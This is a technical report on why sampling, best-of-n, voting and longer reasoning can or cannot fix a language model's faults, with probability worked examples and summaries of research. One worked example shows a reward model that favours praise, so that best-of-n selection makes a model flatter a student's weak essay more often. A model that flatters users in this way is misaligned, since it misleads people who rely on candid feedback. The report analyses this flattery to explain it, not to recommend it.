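# Limits of Inference-Time Search as a Fix for Undesirable Model Behaviour

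## What sampling and search do to a fixed model

Inference-time search is any method that draws or explores several candidate responses from a language model and returns one of them, without changing the model. A language model's output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set by training the model on text. When a trained model answers badly, developers can change the weights by training it further. They can also leave the weights alone and use more computation on each answer, either by sampling many responses and keeping one or by having the model write out more reasoning before its final answer. Researchers call this extra computation test-time compute.

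Undesirable behaviour includes factual errors, such as a false date; reasoning errors, such as a dropped minus sign; and safety failures, such as telling users what they want to hear or helping someone make a poison. Because of how a model produces text, a search procedure that removes one of these can leave another untouched or make it more frequent.

### From a prompt to a distribution over responses

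A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole response is a product:

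p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

With the weights fixed, every possible response to a prompt has a definite probability. This probability distribution is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Two samples differ because each is a separate random draw from the policy. Small differences grow because every later token depends on the earlier ones, including whether the response opened with "Yes" or "It depends."

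Users can often adjust how random the draw is. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of inference-time algorithms, describes the usual control, temperature, as a number that divides every logit before the conversion to probabilities. Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. The top token has a 67% chance at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. Temperature never changes the tokens' order. As it approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Other settings exclude less probable tokens, for instance by allowing only the k most probable.

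Greedy decoding picks the likeliest token at each step, which need not produce the likeliest whole response, and the likeliest response may be an odd one anyway. Welleck and colleagues borrow an illustration from coin-tossing: if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is not a typical result. It is therefore not quite right to treat greedy output as the model's real answer and sampling as noise added to it.

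Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers in practice either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post, traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it adds, the order can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Small differences like this can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Some current models also offer little control over temperature. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, users must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* model card. Reasoning is always on, and users choose a level of effort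 instead.

### Methods that choose among outputs

In the simplest form of search, resampling, the software draws responses from the model one at a time and returns the first that passes a checker. The checker can be anything that judges a response, such as a suite of software tests, a program that verifies mathematical proofs or another language model. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish checkers that never accept a bad response, such as proof checkers, from imperfect ones such as test suites, which a faulty program can pass. The opposite mistake, rejecting a good response, usually does less harm, because the software only has to draw again.

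This loop reduces the probability of rejected responses to zero and scales up the probabilities of accepted ones in proportion, so it can't return a response that the policy could not already produce. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, a clear correct answer 30% of the time and a clumsy correct answer 20% of the time. With a perfect checker, the loop returns the clear answer 60% of the time and the clumsy one 40% of the time, after two draws on average.

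Best-of-n draws a fixed number of responses, n, and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained to give each response a numerical score as a proxy for its quality. Unlike the resampling loop, best-of-n always returns a response. If all n candidates are bad, the user gets the highest-scoring one, with no sign that anything went wrong.

Majority voting does not need a scorer. The software samples n responses, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one, so responses that reach the same answer by different reasoning are counted together. A program must be able to match the answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters, so there is no obvious way to use majority voting on essays.

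Search can also work step by step on unfinished responses. Welleck and colleagues describe an algorithm that generates several possible next steps from a partial solution, scores the results and decides which to extend. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions, while tree search can return to a branch it left earlier. The scorer is often a process reward model, which judges each step, rather than an outcome reward model, which judges only the finished answer. Scoring partial solutions reduces the computation wasted on a bad opening, because the search can drop it before generating the rest. But a noisy scorer can cause the search to discard a promising partial solution just as early.

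The last method is longer reasoning, in which the model writes intermediate text, its chain of thought, before giving an answer that depends on that text. It may also criticise and revise a draft. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) divides the field into parallel methods (which generate many separate outputs), sequential methods (which work through intermediate steps), and hybrids. Google's Gemini Deep Think is a hybrid. According to InfoQ (2025), it generates several solutions in parallel and revises or combines them as it goes. Google also used reinforcement learning to encourage the model to use these long reasoning paths, so gains from such a system come partly from training as well as from the extra computation.

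### Changing the weights instead

Training adjusts a model's weights to make some responses more probable and others less. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods by what they change. Test-time scaling, their name for the methods above, takes a model with frozen weights, a prompt and a budget of samples, reasoning steps or tool calls, and returns an answer. It usually leaves no lasting change, so the next user who enters the same prompt gets the same model, and the search has to be run again. Training takes a lot of compute once, but its effects then reach every later response, including responses to prompts that nobody had in mind.

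The two approaches can be combined. Developers can sample many responses, keep those that pass a check and train the model on them, in which case the lasting change comes from the new weights. Some deployed systems even update their own weights from the inputs they receive. Niu and colleagues class this as test-time learning, but this report counts it as training. A search engine that puts a document into the prompt changes the distribution of responses without changing the weights, but it does so by adding information from outside the model.

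### What a fix by sampling needs

Choosing among samples can repair a fault only if the policy can produce a good response and something recognises that response before it takes effect. As Niu and colleagues point out, evaluation cannot recover a good solution that is absent from the candidates.

"Within reach" has to mean that a practical number of samples would find the response. The formula that converts logits to probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability, so plain sampling can in principle produce almost any response. A response with probability p takes 1/p independent draws on average to appear, so repeated sampling easily finds a one-in-ten response but is very unlikely to find a one-in-a-billion response in practice.

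Search has to happen before an output takes effect, and this requirement matters most for agents, which act through tools as well as write. A chat system can hold back ten drafts while a checker reads them, but an agent that has sent an email cannot unsend it by drawing a second sample. Niu and colleagues list unsafe side effects among the ways tool use goes wrong. Search over actions therefore works only before the actions are taken, or where someone can try them in a disposable copy of the environment.

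Longer reasoning does not fit this scheme neatly, because it changes the distribution from which the final answer comes. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, describe two separate knobs. One acts on the output, by drawing candidates and selecting among them. The other acts on the input, by adding tokens that the model then conditions on. If z stands for the reasoning text, the chance of a final answer y is

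p(y | x) = the sum, over every possible z, of p(z | x) × p(y | x, z).

An answer that is very improbable immediately after the question can become the most likely continuation once the model has written the right intermediate steps. A user or developer can also alter z directly. Niu and colleagues describe a technique that prolongs reasoning by inserting the word "Wait", sometimes repeatedly. The weights stay the same, but the final answer comes from a different conditional distribution, and no outside checker is needed to select it. The shift is not guaranteed to be an improvement, because the answer also depends on any mistakes made early in z.

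### One student, three faults

Suppose a student writing an essay on a local railway asks a model to work out a train's average speed, give the year the line opened, and assess her draft, which is weak.

The model miscalculates the speed in 30% of samples, but the student can get the right answer without anyone retraining the model. Both conditions can be met here. The chance that four independent samples are all wrong is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, and a few lines of code can redo the sum and reject the wrong results. Voting should also work well, because 70% of samples give the right answer. Longer reasoning might lower the error rate, if writing out each line of the calculation makes a mistake less likely.

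The model gives the same false date for the opening year in every sample, so the first condition fails. A checker with access to the railway's records would reject every candidate and never finish, best-of-n would return the best-phrased version of the false date, and a vote would choose that date unanimously. Raising the temperature may shift some probability to other years, but those are guesses, and identifying the right one requires the records. Sampling is then unnecessary, because anyone who has the records can put the correct date directly in the prompt.

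*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a confident error by trying paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions and different sampling settings to see whether any of them brings out the correct answer. If one does, the knowledge was accessible, but the original wording failed to elicit it. The paper compares this to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah. If none of the variations works, fixing the error probably requires retraining or outside knowledge. That conclusion depends on which variations were tried, because another paraphrase could always bring out the correct answer.

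Kim and colleagues call the persistent kind of error a confabulation, but *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word for nearly the opposite, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. The paper distinguishes these errors from ones that stay the same because the training data contained a misconception. The student's false date could easily be an error of this second kind.

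In the third request, about the draft, the model says candidly that the essay needs work in 70% of samples and flatters her in 30%, the same fault rate as for the arithmetic. Suppose the scorer is a reward model that always ranks praise above criticism. Best-of-four then returns a candid answer only if all four samples are candid, which happens 24% of the time, so flattery rises from 30% to 76%. With sixteen samples it exceeds 99%. The second condition has failed, so each extra sample makes flattery more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the general rule that best-of-n amplifies any undesirable trait overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses.

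The reward model needs replacing. If its replacement reliably ranked candour above flattery, choosing from the same four samples would give the student an honest answer more than 99% of the time, without any change to the model that generates them. Retraining that model using the old reward model's scores would not help, because the retrained model would also favour praise.

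## Whether the model can produce a good answer at all

Search can only return answers the model generates, so its success depends partly on p, the probability that a single sample for a given prompt is good. Coverage, also called pass@n or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of n samples is good. It ignores the problem of finding the good sample, so it equals the success rate of a search with a perfect checker.

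### Coverage for a single prompt

One sample is bad with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all n are bad with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent sample has probability p of being good, the chance that none of n samples is good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 5% takes n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) samples, or roughly 3/p when p is small.

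| p | Average draws until the first good response | Draws for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | about 300,000 |

The formula depends on attempts being independent, which Bay and Yearick tested in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) using a public log. In each of five sessions, a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. Its success rate on a given problem hardly varied between sessions beyond what chance would produce (they put the correlation at 0.0007, where 1 would mean that attempts in a session succeed or fail together). Samples can still look very similar when the policy puts most of its probability on a few approaches. This may keep p low, but the formula still holds.

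### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than a prompt

The failure rate on a single prompt falls exponentially with the number of samples, but a benchmark mixes easy and hard prompts, so its average failure rate falls much more slowly. Suppose p, the chance that one sample solves a prompt, ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the benchmark. The average failure rate after n samples, the mean of (1 − p)ⁿ, is then 1/(n + 1), so 9 samples leave 10% of prompts unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. If every prompt had p = 0.5, the same average, 9 samples would leave only 0.2% unsolved and 99 would leave practically none.

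Easy prompts are solved early, so after n samples, most of the remaining failures are on prompts where the chance of success per sample, p, is below about 1/n. The number of such prompts determines how fast the benchmark improves. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove that failures fall as a power law, in proportion to n⁻ᵇ, if the density of prompts near p = 0 behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ and, under mild conditions, only if it does. When prompts are spread evenly near p = 0, b is 1 and halving the failures takes twice as many samples. When b is 0.3, many more prompts have p close to zero, and halving the failures takes about ten times as many samples.

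They checked this against two sets of logs, one of small open models attempting 128 mathematics problems and the other of attempts to jailbreak several well-known models, or get them to comply with harmful requests. In both, the curve for each prompt was exponential. The average usually followed a power law, but attacks on Llama 3 8B improved faster than that because every harmful prompt succeeded within the budget, leaving no tail of very hard ones.

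Prompts with p = 0 limit coverage. If they make up a tenth of a benchmark, coverage can approach 90% but not exceed it. Exact zeros should be rare under plain sampling, but they can arise when the software excludes improbable tokens or cuts responses off at a maximum length. In practice, a tiny p has the same effect.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

The best-known measurements are now two years old. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 128 from the harder MATH. They used two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the logs and reported these figures:

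| Benchmark | Model | Success rate of one sample | Coverage at 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 77% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 70B | 93% | 100% |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 27% | 98% |
| MATH | Llama 3 70B | 48% | 98% |

On MATH, a hundred samples from the 8B model left 17% of problems unsolved, and 10,000 samples left 1.6%, or two problems out of 128. If every problem had p = 0.27, a hundred samples would almost certainly have solved them all, so these results show how much the variation in difficulty between problems matters. Coverage also overstates what a user without a checker would get, since majority voting on the 8B model's GSM8K answers levels off at 87%.

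Brown and colleagues scored only the final answer on these two benchmarks, so a lucky guess counted as correct. They read 105 of the 8B model's reasoning chains that ended in the right answer to a GSM8K problem, and judged more than 90% of them valid. This suggests that lucky guesses were uncommon on GSM8K, but they may matter more in some of the other results. Pythia-160M, a small model that gets 0.27% of MATH problems right on one attempt, reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts. Many MATH answers are short numbers, so guesses probably account for a good part of that coverage.

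Guessing a working program is much harder. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, while the Pythia models solved none. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

Current agents show the same dependence on the spread of p. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave each agent four attempts at each of 250 software security tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66. Retrying can only help on tasks with mixed results. Opus 5.5 had more of these, so it solved more tasks within four attempts (79.2% against 72.8%), although the two agents' single-attempt success rates were within three percentage points of each other. Opus 5.5 also solved 33 tasks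 that GPT-6 Astra failed every time, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 failed every time. When one model keeps failing a task, switching to another may therefore work better than sampling the same one again.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose 1,000 samples contain no good response. If the probability p of a good response were 0.003, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.003. In general, if all n samples fail, p is below about 3/n at the same confidence level. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound for 1,024 draws as 0.29%. Four failures give a much weaker bound. On any one of the 68 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed four times, p could be as high as 53%.

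A bound of 0.003 is compatible with p = 0, but also with p = 0.002, in which case another 1,000 samples would have an 86% chance of containing a good response. More failures lower the bound but never bring it to zero.

The bound also assumes that the prompt was chosen before anyone saw the results. If a researcher runs thousands of prompts and keeps the ones that failed, the model will have failed some of them only through bad luck. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed in all 128 attempts. When they drew 128 new samples for each, the model solved 19% of the problems.

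Small counts make comparisons between models unreliable too. Cheng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each question on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from the same model before and after further training. Coverage fell from 27 to 25 of the 30 questions on the 2024 exam and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 exam. For three of the four questions that changed, the difference was between no correct responses and one to three, and the change in coverage was not distinguishable from chance on either exam. If a model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering a question correctly on each try, a batch of 1,024 responses will contain no correct answer 37% of the time.

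Sometimes a model seems unable to solve a problem because the checker is wrong. Llama 3 70B missed one GSM8K problem in all 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for that problem was wrong. The smaller 8B model occasionally gave the key's incorrect answer and so got credit for solving the problem. On CodeContests, Brown and colleagues ran solutions already known to be correct through the tests, and for 35 of 122 problems the tests rejected at least one of them. A long run of failures is therefore evidence about the model only if the checker accepts good answers.

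### Rare good answers and an imperfect scorer

With a perfect checker, the only cost of a small p is extra sampling. With an imperfect scorer there is a second cost, which no amount of sampling removes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse it by comparing a selection algorithm with some better policy, π*. If π(y | x) is the model's own probability of response y to prompt x, the coverage coefficient is

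C = the average of π*(y | x) / π(y | x), over responses y drawn from π*.

A large coefficient means poor coverage. If π* is the model's own policy restricted to its good responses, every ratio equals 1/p, so C is 100 when p = 0.01.

Huang and colleagues measure the scorer's error as ε², the squared difference between its score and the true quality, averaged over responses drawn from the model. Regret is the amount by which the algorithm's average true quality falls short of that of π*. They prove that for any algorithm that only samples from the model and consults the scorer, and for any C from 16 up to the largest value the model's policy allows, there is a case where

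regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²).

For example, if C is 100 and the scorer's typical error is 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the regret can be at least 0.25.

Averaging over the model's usual responses hides the scorer's errors on rare ones. Suppose the model's ordinary responses are worth 0.5, a different kind of response appears 1% of the time, and the scorer gives everything 0.5. The rare response could be worth either 1 or 0. The scorer is off by 0.5 on it in both cases, but because it is so rare, the mean squared error ε² is only 0.0025. An algorithm sees the same samples with the same scores in both cases, so it must return the rare response equally often in each. If it does so at least half the time, it loses at least 0.25 on average when the rare response is worth 0. If it does so less often, it loses more than 0.25 on average when the rare response is worth 1. Drawing more samples would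 not help, because their scores would also be the same in both cases.

The theorem describes a worst case, and a particular reward model might be accurate on rare good responses. If the reward model is perfect, ε is zero and the bound disappears. The bound is tight up to a constant factor, since the paper also gives an algorithm whose regret matches it. To do better in the worst case, a developer needs a more accurate reward model or a model that produces good answers more often.

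### How far best-of-n can move a policy

Best-of-n can only return a response that appears among the n samples, so it can make any response at most n times as likely as before. Researchers usually measure the overall shift by the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that, whichever scorer is used,

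KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. The limit is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so about sixty times as many samples allow a little over three times the shift.

The formula can be derived from a response's rank by score, u, which runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. When no single response has much probability, the rank of one draw is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n ranks has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density under best-of-n, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

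Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues refute this with a model that gives each of two outputs half the time. Best-of-n can at most make the preferred output certain, which is a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is more plausible for an essay than for a one-word answer.

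The bound also shows why best-of-n needs so many samples to find rare answers. Raising the probability of a class of responses from 0.00001 to 0.95 requires a KL divergence of at least 10.7, which the formula doesn't allow until n is about 125,000. The actual requirement, given by the coverage formula, is about 300,000. Training has no comparable cap on KL divergence, but Beirami and colleagues point out that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the model largely keeps its existing capabilities.

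### Changing p without training

All of these calculations hold the prompt fixed. A new prompt gives a new p, and the change can be large when the model knows how to carry out a method but rarely chooses it. Cheng and colleagues analyse reasoning as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. On this view,

p = the sum, over strategies, of (chance of choosing the strategy) × (chance that it then gives a good answer).

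Suppose only one strategy works, and the model uses it in one of every thousand samples but then succeeds half the time. The chance that a given sample succeeds is then 0.0005, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 6,000 samples. If a hint in the prompt makes the model use that strategy every time, the chance per sample rises to 0.5 and five samples are enough.

Labiad and colleagues tried this on 1,000 problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed 128 times. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote up to ten hints for each problem. The larger model, with its weights unchanged, then made 128 new attempts at each problem, divided among the hints.

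| Hints in the prompt | Problems solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Generic advice, such as breaking the problem into parts | 22.6% |
| Trained small model's hints for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Hints from the small model before training | 28.9% |
| Hints from the small model after training | 39.2% |

The last row did involve training, but only of the model that wrote the hints. Hints from the untrained small model already helped, and generating them added less than 0.3% to the computation. Most of the gain came from hints that suited the problem, and only 0.44% of them contained the answer.

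Using several hints reduces the risk that a bad hint ruins every attempt. Suppose p is 0.001 without hints, and that one hint in ten raises it to 0.05 while the other nine reduce it to zero. Without hints, 128 attempts give 12% coverage. If the attempts are split about evenly among the hints, the thirteen that use the helpful hint give 49%, even though the other 115 have no chance of success.

Claims that a prompting method improves coverage need a fair baseline. Labiad and colleagues also re-ran an earlier hint method on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and found that its reported advantage largely disappeared. In the original comparison, ordinary sampling could draw only from the most probable tokens that together made up half of the total probability. When they raised this threshold to 95% and increased the temperature, ordinary sampling did as well as the hints or slightly better.

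Documents and tools can change p even more. Giving the model the railway's records would do this for the student's question about the opening year, and a model that usually gets a long multiplication wrong could get it right almost every time by using a calculator.

Feedback on earlier attempts is another such input. In repeated sampling every attempt has the same p, whereas a model that sees its previous attempts and their scores can improve as it goes. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one behind the regret bound, proves that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can be built to learn from such scores which of several built-in methods suits the task. The paper also reports controlled experiments that support this, but it doesn't follow that every existing model uses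 feedback well.

Low coverage under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model needs training. The evidence is stronger, though never conclusive, if coverage stays low with varied prompts, relevant documents and suitable tools. In Labiad and colleagues' experiment, 61% of the problems remained unsolved after 128 attempts even with the best hints, and some of those might have been solved with a better hint or more samples.

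## Choosing by majority vote

Even when the samples include a good response, it still has to be identified. Majority voting tries to do this without a checker by choosing the most common answer, even if that answer has less than half the votes. Researchers call this self-consistency when all the samples come from one model. The hope is that correct samples will agree while incorrect ones differ, because a problem has only one right answer but many wrong ones.

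### Where the vote settles

Suppose the most common answer to a prompt, or mode, has probability u and the runner-up has probability v. As the number of samples n grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, by the law of large numbers. Once every share is less than (u − v)/2 away from its probability, the mode wins the vote, whether or not it is correct. More samples therefore push voting accuracy on that prompt towards 100% if the mode is correct and towards 0% if it is wrong. Over a benchmark, accuracy approaches the share of prompts whose mode is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

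Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, use a bound on how fast this happens. The chance that the runner-up gets at least as many votes as the mode is at most

(1 − (√u − √v)²)ⁿ.

The derivation tracks a number that starts at 1. Each sample that gives the runner-up multiplies the number by t, where t > 1, and each sample that gives the mode divides it by t. The final number is at least 1 exactly when the runner-up has tied with or beaten the mode, so the probability of that is at most the number's average value. Each sample multiplies this average by 1 − u − v + vt + u/t, which is smallest at t = √(u/v), where it equals 1 − (√u − √v)².

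Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30%. If the other 70% is spread over fourteen wrong answers at 5% each, the correct answer is the most likely one. Adding up the bound for all fourteen shows that a vote of 64 samples has less than a 1.2% chance of going wrong. Now suppose the correct answer still has 30%, but one wrong answer has 40% and six others have 5% each. A vote of 100 samples is then correct only about 11% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 less than 0.01% of the time. Coverage is the same in both cases, 97% after ten samples.

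On a yes-or-no question, all wrong votes go to the same answer, so majority voting favours the correct answer only if each vote has a more than 50% chance of being right. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B judged whether coding agents' work met the items of a marking scheme. It usually misjudged a fifth of the items, and on those its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero is partly an artefact, because these items were defined as the ones on which most of the nine judgements were wrong.

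A benchmark mixes prompts where the model's most common answer is right with prompts where it is wrong, so accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 45% of the time on the other half, one vote scores 62.5%, nine votes score 68%, and 101 votes score 58%. With more votes, the score falls towards 50%. Accuracy on the easier half quickly approaches 100%, while accuracy on the harder half falls slowly because 45% is close to even. The modal ceiling is therefore a long-run limit, and a small number of votes can beat it. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) classifies the possible curves and cites GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice physics questions as a case where accuracy rose and then fell.

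### The gap between voting and coverage

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting accuracy on MATH-500, using the same Llama-3.2-1B log as in their test of independence. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88% with all 256 samples, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, so on 43% of the problems the vote missed a right answer that the model had produced. Voting still did much better than a single sample, largely because the wrong answers were split among many alternatives, which let the right answer win without a majority. Only 20% of the problems had a right answer in more than half of the samples, and more than half of the vote's successes came from the other problems.

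This is a very small model, and the gap is narrower for stronger ones. Bay and Yearick report that voting with Llama 3 70B reached 97% on GSM8K, with coverage of 100%. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models of up to 30 billion parameters on 150 questions from 2025 and 2026 mathematics competitions. With 16 samples per question, voting was right 78.4% of the time and coverage was 87.7%. The right answer was among the samples in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. A perfect way of choosing would have fixed those errors, but the rest needed more samples or a better model.

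Li and Long found a similar split with GPT-4.1 mini on MATH-500. With nine samples per problem, the majority vote chose a wrong answer on 28.4% of problems, but the right answer appeared among the samples and lost on only 6.6%. They cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, which probably kept the model from reaching some answers.

Asking the same model again does little to close the gap. Ma and Zhang drew eight more solutions and replaced the originally selected answer only if at least six agreed on a different one, which changed almost nothing. They then had the model write eight programs to compute the answer, ran them and applied the same rule. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Running a program can catch arithmetic errors, but the program will still run if the model has misread the problem.

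A very small vote may also miss the mode, the model's most probable answer. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a vote of five samples with the greedy answer from models of a billion parameters or fewer. Voting turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts. It usually corrected more answers than it spoiled, but in one of eight comparisons it lowered accuracy by three percentage points. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer received at most two of the five votes.

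Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two random wrong answers are identical. In the invented case above, this chance is 7% when errors scatter and 36% when one wrong answer gets 40% of the votes. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it, and it rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks.

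This should make voting worse, but reasoning also makes mistakes rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Giving more weight to votes that looked more confident never beat a plain vote by more than chance could explain, across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

### Different models as voters

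More samples can't fix a wrong mode, but another model may have a different one. How much it adds depends on whether the models fail on the same questions. Suppose n voters have similar error rates, and the errors of any two have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error rate is then the same as that of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent voters. With ρ above zero, this effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many voters there are.

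Repeated samples from one model on one question are independent, but their errors tend to be correlated across a whole test because some questions are hard for that model. Errors are also correlated between models when the same questions are hard for both. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The average errors of two different models had a correlation of about 0.65 across questions, on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Averaging more samples or more models removes little of this shared error.

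In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the formula to models that judge which of two responses is better. Their main panel had ten judges, from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above about five.

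The effective number says how precisely the votes pin down an average, and does not predict how accurate the vote will be. On 400 pairs of responses that several panels judged, the panel with the lowest effective number had the most accurate vote:

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
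| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges (models among the strongest available) all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. They were accurate mainly because each was accurate alone, and voting added about one percentage point. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the frontier judges were weaker, and the mixed panel scored 71.3% against their 68.0%.

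Picking models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Among the frontier judges, Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models.

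When one voter is much better than the rest, the others can outvote it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Ma and Zhang also found no clear case in which combining two of their reasoning models beat using the more accurate one alone.

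### When agreement across models works

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) reports a case where choosing answers by agreement between models worked better than scoring each step with a process reward model. Qwen3-235B generated twelve candidate solutions per problem. A panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then solved each problem once without seeing the candidates, and the panel's most common answer determined which candidate was chosen.

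| Method of choosing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among the twelve candidates | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Process reward model with 72B parameters | 94.6% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
| Agreement across four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

The panel's advantage over the process reward model on MATH-500 is small but larger than chance would explain. Its advantage on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, could be due to chance, and AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. The GPQA scores are also not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they are weak evidence about science questions that a model usually gets right. An outcome reward model, AceMath-72B, matched the panel on AIME 2024 and came within a percentage point of it on MATH-500.

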